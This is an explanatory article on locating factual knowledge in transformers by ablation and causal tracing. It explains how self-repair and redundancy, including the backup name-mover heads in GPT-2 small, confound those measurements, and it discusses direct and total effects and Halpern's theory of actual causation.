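# Self-repair and redundancy in transformers as a confound when locating facts by ablation

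## How interventions are used to locate a fact in a transformer

A large language model will complete the sentence "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", although the prompt does not contain the answer. The model learned the association during training, so its weights must encode it. Fact localisation is the attempt to identify which components of a model hold or retrieve a given fact. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. It is also useful for correcting a single outdated or false fact by editing weights, which requires choosing which weights to change.

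Most attempts to locate a fact in a transformer rely on interventions. Researchers disable one part of the network, or repair one part of a damaged run, and measure how the answer changes. Because later parts of a transformer compute their outputs from those of earlier parts, disabling an early part also changes what the later parts do, and this change often offsets some of the damage. The offsetting change is called compensation, and its measured size is called self-repair. Compensation makes the disabled part look less important than it was. How badly this misleads the search for facts depends on how a transformer works and on what the interventions measure.

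### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector by adding to it. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model behind much of the early work on facts, has 48 layers. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

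$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the running sum, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. The running sum is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: every component reads from it and adds its output back, so the output of one component can influence any later component and not only the next layer.

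Attention heads, of which each layer has several, are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes how much the current position should draw on each earlier position, then adds a transformed version of the information there to the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats these two steps as separable units of a head.

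A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. The units between the two matrices are its neurons. Many researchers think of an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values, in which the first matrix detects a pattern, such as the name of a particular person, and the second adds content associated with that pattern. Here, "component" can mean a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

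After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum (normalisation aside), with one term per component. A researcher can therefore ask how much a single head or MLP layer contributed to the logit for "Seattle".

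### Factual prompts

Experiments on facts use short prompts that name a subject and a relation and leave the model to supply the attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple. Many of these prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built to test edits to a model's facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each record pairs a true attribute with a false one of the same type. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", an example from *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), the true attribute is Virginia and the false one is Milan. With both attributes, researchers can measure the logit of the true one minus the logit of the false one. This difference is a more specific measure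 than the probability of the right answer, because a change that raises or lowers both logits equally does not affect it.

Researchers usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong, since there is no recall to trace. They also tend to score only the first token of the answer, so "Wash" may be scored in place of "Washington". The findings below therefore cover facts that a model already completes correctly, mostly in a single token.

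### Three ways to ablate a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that lacks the information of interest, then running the rest of the model. The choice of replacement matters a good deal.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is simple, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for that output. A head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later components have adapted to it during training. Zeroing the head can therefore push those components outside the range of inputs they normally receive, even if the head had nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers regard zero ablation as more aggressive. In its experiments,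 which cut models down to the components a task needs, zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation to maintain good performance.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. The replacement keeps whatever the component adds on every prompt and removes what is specific to the current one.

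Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the one it produced on a different prompt, and the choice of that prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Outputs from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and sentence form, so any damage points to components that process the landmark. Outputs from an Italian version of the original prompt would instead point to components that track the language.

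### Causal tracing

Ablation disrupts part of a working run of the model, while causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced for facts, restores part of a run that has already been disrupted. Causal tracing takes three runs of the model on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all of its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens as these enter the model. The model now has little information about which subject the prompt names, and the probability of the right answer falls.
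3. In the corrupted run with restoration they add the same noise, but at one chosen position and layer they overwrite the state with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that point runs without further interference.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability that it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer. The name comes from mediation analysis in statistics, where an indirect effect is the part of a cause's influence that passes through a particular intermediate variable. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where restoration helps. The gap between the clean and the corrupted probability sets the scale of the map. (Meng and colleagues call this gap the total effect. In work on ablation the same phrase means something else, the whole change in a logit when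 a researcher ablates a component and later ones are free to respond.)

Across 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject raised the average to 15.0%. This indirect effect of about 6.6 percentage points is a little over a third of the 18.6-point gap between the two runs.

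The result depends on how the subject is corrupted. Meng and colleagues (2022) used noise three times the standard deviation of the token vectors and found that much weaker noise left too small a gap to measure anything. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, even noise slightly below Meng and colleagues' level can leave the model able to find the right completion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing the subject with a different one instead of adding noise, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave in ways it otherwise does not.

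### Tests of necessity and of sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for the model to produce the answer. Removing any component will probably do some damage, so a careful test includes a control. Li and Subramani ablate a set of components, then a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. They count only the extra accuracy lost from ablating the original set as evidence that it mattered. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state in an otherwise corrupted run is sufficient to bring the answer back.

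Ablation and restoration results don't imply each other, as a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In it, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Ablating either one breaks the completion, so both are necessary. If we corrupt both words and then restore only the head's output, the model doesn't recover the answer, because the neuron still lacks a clean "Peace". Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer completely, because that output was saved from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Every restored state likewise carries the results of all the clean computation before it. A high indirect effect at layer 15 is therefore evidence that the needed information had arrived by layer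 15, but it doesn't show which weights supplied it.

### The 2022 result

Meng and colleagues found two sites where restoration helped. The first was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from that position. Attention accounted for most of the effect there. The second was the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where the MLP layers accounted for most of the effect. The effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at the 6.6 points given above, in a window centred on layer 17, while the effect of restoring attention outputs at the same token reached only 1.6 points.

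A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers caused the effect of restoring a state or were merely near the components that did. The researchers restored a state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that they could not respond to the restored state. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. The researchers therefore proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it, which attention in the upper layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

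This became the standard picture of a localised fact, but the data behind it were less clear-cut. Restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time and concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. The last subject token was not always the important one. The decisive word was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

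### Recall in three stages

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how the information travels once the model has it. The paper uses CounterFact prompts in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and describes the process in three stages.

The model first adds information about the subject to the state at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues measured what a state contains by converting it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counting how many of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 XL reduced it by about 88%, while zeroing attention over a similar range of layers reduced it by less than 30%. The state at this stage holds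 many attributes at once. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

Next, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in higher layers, so information about the relation arrives first.

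Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that the relation specifies. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The extracted attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads were doing more than copying the top-ranked token.

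The account separates storage (the weights that turn a subject into its attributes) from read-out (the later step that carries the requested attribute to the answer). However, in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. This suggests that some heads both store associations and read them out.

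### Replications in newer models

The early MLP site has held up reasonably well. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two models that predict text from left to right (LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two diffusion models that fill in masked tokens using the words on both sides (LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B). All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site dominated by attention. Park and Jo also ran the opposite test on the diffusion models, zeroing windows of MLP layers, and it ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98).

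The strength of the effect varied far more than its location. Park and Jo divided each indirect effect by the gap that the corruption had opened, so that models could be compared. Among the facts that each model predicted most confidently, the peak recovery was 86% of the gap in LLaMA but 31% in LLaDA. A difference remained when they compared facts of equal confidence, and they concluded that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that no single MLP layer in LLaDA-8B had an indirect effect above about 0.03, and that the early layers were sufficient only as a block.

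Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Those of the GPT and LLaMA families mostly repeated the 2022 pattern, but in models based on Qwen the early attention layers also had large indirect effects. Park and Jo also found that early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen. However, Choe and colleagues' tests did not agree with each other. When they restored a state in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but kept the most important attention layer corrupted, the indirect effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they kept the corresponding MLP layer corrupted. They suggest that information can flow around a blocked attention layer by other paths. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) also finds parallel paths, in this case for facts whose answer depends on a date in the prompt.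 One path goes through the last subject token and another goes straight from the date to the final position, and most queries use both.

### Two inferences and a confound

Locating a fact from measurements like these requires an inference. Researchers using ablation may infer that a fact is not in a component because removing that component changes the answer little. With causal tracing, they may infer that the fact is in a particular state if restoring that state brings the answer back. Both inferences can fail when a model has more than one way of reaching the answer.

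A confound is an influence on the measured outcome other than the one the experimenter means to measure. An experimenter locating a fact wants to know what a component contributes to the answer in the intact model, but can only observe how the answer changes after an intervention. That change also includes any compensation by other components. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Seattle", and ablating it makes later components add 1.5 more than before. The logit drops by only 0.5, so the head appears to contribute a quarter of what it actually did.

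The number alone is not enough to tell where the extra 1.5 came from. The model may have a second copy of the fact in other weights, or it may have only one copy that a second head can also read. Or the ablation may have changed the inputs of later components in a way that happened to favour the right answer. Only a second copy would mean that the model stores the fact more widely than the ablation suggests.

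## Direct effect, total effect and the measurement of self-repair

Measuring self-repair requires both the direct and total effects of a component. The direct effect is the component's direct contribution to the answer's logit, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the component is ablated and later components respond. If later components did not respond, the ablation would only remove the direct effect from the logit. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and this predicted change.

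### Why direct effects add up

The finished residual stream at the final position is a sum of component outputs. (The vector of the last prompt token, which starts the sum, counts as one more component.) The model divides this sum by a scale $\sigma$, which is proportional to its length, and takes the dot product with a fixed vector $w$ that belongs to the answer token. Leaving out a constant, the logit of the answer is

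$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

where $c_i$ is the output of component $i$. The term $w \cdot c_i / \sigma$ is that component's direct effect, $\text{DE}_i$.

Only $\sigma$ prevents us from treating these terms separately, because it depends on all the outputs at once. If removing one head lowered $\sigma$ from 10 to 9, the contribution of every other component would grow by about 11%, although none of them had changed its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) therefore keep $\sigma$ at its value from the intact run when calculating direct effects. The direct effects then add up to the logit, and removing one component's output subtracts exactly one term. Both papers also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary,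 since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

McGrath and colleagues define the effects of an ablation in the notation of causal inference. Let $u$ be the prompt, $Y$ the answer's logit and $Z$ the output of the component, which the ablation changes to $\tilde z$. Let $M$ stand for all the other components, with values $m(u)$ in the intact run. Then

$$\Delta\text{DE} = Y(u \mid do(Z=\tilde z,\ M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

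$$\text{TE} = Y(u \mid do(Z=\tilde z)) - Y(u)$$

Here $do(\cdot)$ means the researcher sets a value by hand. The first formula gives the change in the component's direct effect, because it holds everything else at its intact value. The second gives the total effect, because the other components recompute their outputs. If the replacement output has no direct effect on the answer, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is $-\text{DE}$.

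On factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that ablation usually did less damage than the direct effect predicted. One would expect it to do at least as much. Ablating a head that writes 0.5 to the logit of "Seattle" removes that 0.5, and it also removes an input that later components may rely on, so some of them may work less well and lower the logit further.

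### The self-repair formula

Rushing and Nanda measure the discrepancy as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so later parts of the model have made up three fifths of the loss.

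The same formula covers several quite different outcomes:

| Direct effect of the head | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.55 | Overcompensation |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later parts broke |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that opposed the answer |

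The overcompensation row uses figures from a real experiment by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026). In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, they studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that was not repeated. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, they estimated that removing 0.5 logits of direct effect from the heads that retrieve the name led the rest of the model to add about 0.55, so the difference ended up slightly more in favour of the correct name than before. Rushing and Nanda also saw overcompensation on individual tokens when they ablated single heads.

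The last two rows have the same self-repair but opposite explanations, so the self-repair value is hard to interpret without the sign of the direct effect. When the direct effect is positive and self-repair is negative, Rushing and Nanda call the result "downstream breakage" and do not count it as repair. One would have expected this outcome from ablation.

Because the logit is a sum, researchers can also work out which components supplied the repair. Components before the ablated one do not change, so

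$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later } j} \Delta\text{DE}_j + N$$

where $N$ is what remains after the sum, namely the effect of the new value of $\sigma$ in the ablated run. McGrath and colleagues call the sum without $N$ the compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer it runs over all later attention and MLP layers, including the MLP layer that immediately follows.

Gupta and colleagues split the sum further, into heads that normally push the answer down and everything else. When they ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the output kept 0.97 logits more than it would have if nothing had responded. Of this, 0.32 came from the suppressing heads, which pushed the answer down less after the ablation, 0.51 came from the remaining heads and MLP layers, and about 0.14 came from normalisation. The 0.51 is a net figure, because some components' contributions rose and others fell.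 A self-repair of zero could also be the sum of two large responses in opposite directions.

### What the formula measures badly

Reporting self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect is often misleading, because a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. On a token where its direct effect is 0.01, a logit change of 0.2 from any cause produces a self-repair of about 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. To limit this problem, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect, and in some analyses they clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100. They acknowledge that these choices affect the results. After clipping, an average of 30% might mean that every token regained 30% of the loss, or that 30% of tokens regained all of it and the rest none.

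A more serious limitation for anyone trying to locate facts is that self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it can measure compensation in read-out, but not in storage at the subject's position. Only components at the final position can write directly to the answer's logit, since anything at an earlier position needs an attention head to carry its output forward. The MLP layers at the last subject token, which Meng and colleagues identified as the main early site of factual recall, therefore have a direct effect of zero. For these layers $\Delta\text{DE}$ is also zero, and the formula returns the total effect. If ablating some of them would have lowered the answer's logit by 2, but other layers restored 1.8 of that, the formula would give a self-repair of −0.2, which looks like mild breakage even though the other layers made up most of the loss.

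### A toy model with two ways to get zero

Even where the formula applies, it does not reveal what kind of response took place. McGrath and colleagues show this with a model of one line:

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad x = u \text{ in the intact model}$$

Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is an early component that copies it, $f$ is a later component that can see both, and $y$ is the output. They ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero, and give two. One is erasure:

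$$f(x,u) = -x$$

The other is repair, in which $f$ equals 0 when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise.

Take $u = 2$. With erasure, the intact model has $x = 2$ and $f = -2$, so $y = 0$. Setting $x$ to zero changes $f$ to zero, so $y$ is still 0. With repair, the intact model has $x = 2$ and $f = 0$, so $y = 2$. Setting $x$ to zero raises $f$ to 2, so $y$ is still 2.

One model has a spare route to the output (repair), and the other has a component that cancelled $x$ all along (erasure). In both, the total effect of $x$ is 0 and its direct effect is 2, so self-repair is also 2. The models differ in the value of $f$ before the ablation, which is −2 under erasure and 0 under repair.

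A third function, $f(x,u) = u - x$, would pass the same test. Like the repair function, it is 0 in the intact model and 2 after the ablation, but it grows in proportion to what is missing instead of switching on. Setting $x$ to 1 would separate the two, because the proportional function gives $f = 1$ and the switch gives $f = 2$. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this objection to self-repair research in general, arguing that deleting a component yields a single point, which cannot distinguish a later component that switches on from one that responds in proportion.

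### Four explanations for a small total effect

Suppose that ablating component A barely changes the answer. There are at least four possible reasons.

- A did nothing for this prompt.
- A did something, but a parallel component B was already supplying enough.
- A did the work, and a backup rose to replace it.
- A did the work, and a component that had been opposing it relaxed.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects two of these with older distinctions in the philosophy of causation. The parallel supplier is a case of overdetermination, in which two causes are active and either would be enough to produce the effect. The backup is a case of preemption, in which one cause is active and prevents the other from acting.

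Overdetermination in a transformer requires something to saturate, either between the components and the measurement or in the measure itself. Without saturation, if two heads each add 2 to the logit of "Seattle", ablating one lowers the logit by 2, and the measurement detects it. Mueller gives the example of a later neuron that two components both excite and that either one alone drives close to its maximum. Probability and accuracy can also saturate. A model that prefers "Seattle" to its only rival by 8 logits gives it a probability of 99.97%, and losing 2 of those logits lowers this to 99.75%. A researcher who counts right answers would see no change. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable.

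A numerical version of each case shows which measurements can distinguish them. In the parallel case, A and B both feed a third component that adds 2 to the logit if either is active. The backup and opposing cases are the toy model with $u = 2$.

| Case | Direct effect of A | Ablate A | Self-repair | Ablate the other component | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A did nothing, and the other component writes 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
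| B was already supplying enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A backup rose | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| An opposing component relaxed | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |

The total effect of A is the same in every row. Adding the direct effect, and with it self-repair, only divides the table into two halves. An idle component has the same values as one with a parallel supplier, and a component with a backup has the same values as one with an opponent. The researcher can distinguish these cases only by also ablating the other component, both alone and together with A.

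This requires knowing which other component to ablate. GPT-2 small, the most studied model in this literature, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller points out that preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others become important. Overdetermination provides no such starting point.

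Measurements on the intact model do not solve the problem either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that while the main component is working, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same influence on the output and the same ablation effect. Any score based only on this information is the same for both. Compensation can therefore hide both the main component, because its loss does little damage, and the backup, because it is idle. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, for example, the right name's logit is on average 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and removing the three heads that mainly supply the right name changes this margin by only 0.28.

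More than one row can apply at once. In GPT-2 XL, stronger contributions from other components and weaker suppression both added to the same 0.97 logits of repair. A single component can also do both. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that lower the answer's logit in the intact model. As the researchers weakened an upstream signal, these neurons lowered the logit less, and past a certain point they began to raise it.

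### What a fully repaired component is worth

If later components fully restore a head's large direct effect after it is ablated, the ablation leaves the output unchanged. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and say that its "true effect" becomes unclear. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that produced it in the intact model or the ones that would have compensated for its loss. They suggest that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation might help.

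Ablation is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, which counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from a standard example where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy's throw does not count as a cause under the test even though it broke the bottle.

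Halpern's definition has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have occurred. Changing the cause would have prevented the effect if some set of other variables had been held at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw was a cause. Holding variables at their actual values never makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

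The repair version of the toy model has the same structure. The later component $f$ was 0 in the intact run. If we freeze it there and set $x$ to zero, the output falls from 2 to 0, so $x$ counts as a cause. We calculate a direct effect the same way, by freezing every other component at its intact value. On Halpern's account, the fully repaired head therefore contributed to the answer, and the direct effect is a reasonable measure of how much.

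In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a score. They patch a set of components with values from another prompt while pinning some of the later components at their original values. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the main name-supplying heads an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups appeared to matter more. With pinning, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Halpern requires only that some suitable choice of pinned variables exists, but computing a score requires choosing specific ones. Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random selections, and the score depends on how they draw those selections.

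For parallel suppliers, the theory supports a weaker conclusion. Halpern discusses a forest fire that either a dropped match or a lightning strike could have started alone. Under his definition, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, allow degrees of responsibility, so each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. By the same reasoning, a component with many parallel suppliers would be less responsible for the answer than a component with none, which seems right if the aim is to describe how widely a model distributes a fact.

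Erasure poses a problem for the appeal to Halpern. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so Halpern's definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable, since the bodyguard only neutralised a danger that his own action had caused. He proposes handling such cases by considering which circumstances are normal.

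Suppose a head writes +2 and a later component, the eraser, always cancels it by writing −2. If we freeze the eraser at −2 and remove the head's +2, the model's output drops from 0 to −2, so the head appears to have been holding the output up. But in the intact toy model, the eraser never works at full strength with nothing to erase, so this direct effect overstates what the head contributed. McGrath and colleagues accordingly warn against judging a layer by its direct effect alone when a later layer routinely undoes part of what it writes. The total effect can also mislead, because it understates the contribution of a head that has a backup.

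## Backup attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs indirect object identification (IOI), a task that involves no stored facts. They found the first known case of self-repair in a language model, in which a group of heads seemed to do little until other heads were removed.

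### The indirect object circuit

A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right completion is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 prompts, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

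The heads that do most of the work form a chain:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, which respond to repeated sequences, supply the same information with the help of previous-token heads, which copy each token's identity to the position after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information and write a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
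3. Three name-mover heads, also at the end of the prompt, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

The researchers checked that the name movers copy names in general by calculating what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced this to a general tendency to suppress words that earlier components already predict.

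### How Wang and colleagues found the backups

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any other name movers. They used mean ablation, averaging over prompts that had the same sentence form but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%.

After the ablation, Wang and colleagues measured again which heads wrote directly to the logits. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The researchers kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, and named them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also helped after the ablation, but these already belonged to another group. With the backups, the full circuit has 26 heads.

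The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. This test would not have revealed that the backups were missing. A smaller circuit with neither backups nor negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The smaller circuit failed only when the researchers also ablated parts of the circuit itself and did the same in the full model. The full model then performed much better because it still had the heads that the smaller circuit left out.

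The eight heads are a mixed group. The table below combines Wang and colleagues' descriptions with measurements from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). Vaidyanathan and colleagues resample-ablated each head using prompts with different names, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already ablated. Head 10.2 is head 2 in layer 10, counting from zero.

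| Head | Behaviour on IOI prompts | Damage from ablating it, once the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | Like a name mover | Changes by at most 0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | Rises by 0.10 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | Rises from 0.05 to 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | Rises by 0.07 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it | Goes from −0.36 (ablation helps) to 0.24 |
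| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | – |

(Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about 9.7. Their main text describes it as copying the repeated name, and their appendix says it writes negatively.)

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers matter about as much after the ablation as before. The largest changes are in heads that copy both names or favour the wrong one. Ablating the name movers cannot change the output of two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so they are all in the same layer as those two or a later one, and heads in the same layer read the same input.

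Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't explain self-repair in general, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

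### The hand-off in numbers

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with zero ablation and a single sentence template, which gave a smaller starting margin of 2.57. They added up the direct contributions of each group of heads to the margin before and after removing the name movers.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
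| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The rows for heads do not add up to the margin because other components, such as MLP layers, also contribute.)

The ablation removed a contribution of 2.52 to the margin, but the margin fell by only 0.28. The eight backup heads supplied 1.11 of the difference, about half of what people usually credit to them. The remaining heads supplied 1.16 by going from opposing the right name to favouring it. Much of that 1.16 probably comes from the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to those two heads.

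Even the 1.11 partly reflects changes in normalisation, not just a response by the backup heads. Gong and colleagues calculated each contribution using that run's own normalisation scale, so a head's calculated contribution can rise even if its output is unchanged. For heads 9.0 and 9.7, this is the only way it can rise.

Gong and colleagues tested more directly whether the backups' response matters by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen. (The backups' contribution in the intact model is also 0.57, but this is a coincidence.) One likely reason the drop was not larger is that heads in the last layer compensated for the frozen backups in layer 10.

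The same test suggests that Wang and colleagues' list is not the best account of which heads compensate. Gong and colleagues selected heads using conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. Only four of the top eight were on Wang and colleagues' list, but freezing those eight caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with wide variation.

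Removing whole groups shows how badly separate ablations can mislead:

| Heads removed | Loss of margin |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 1.30 |

The first two rows make the name movers and the backups look equally unimportant, although the name movers contribute more than four times as much in the intact model. The loss from ablating both groups together is 2.2 times the sum of the two separate losses, and 1.9 times the 0.67 obtained by ablating each of the eleven heads alone and summing the losses. Even without both groups, about half of the margin remains and the model still ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts, so other heads or MLP layers must be able to supply the name.

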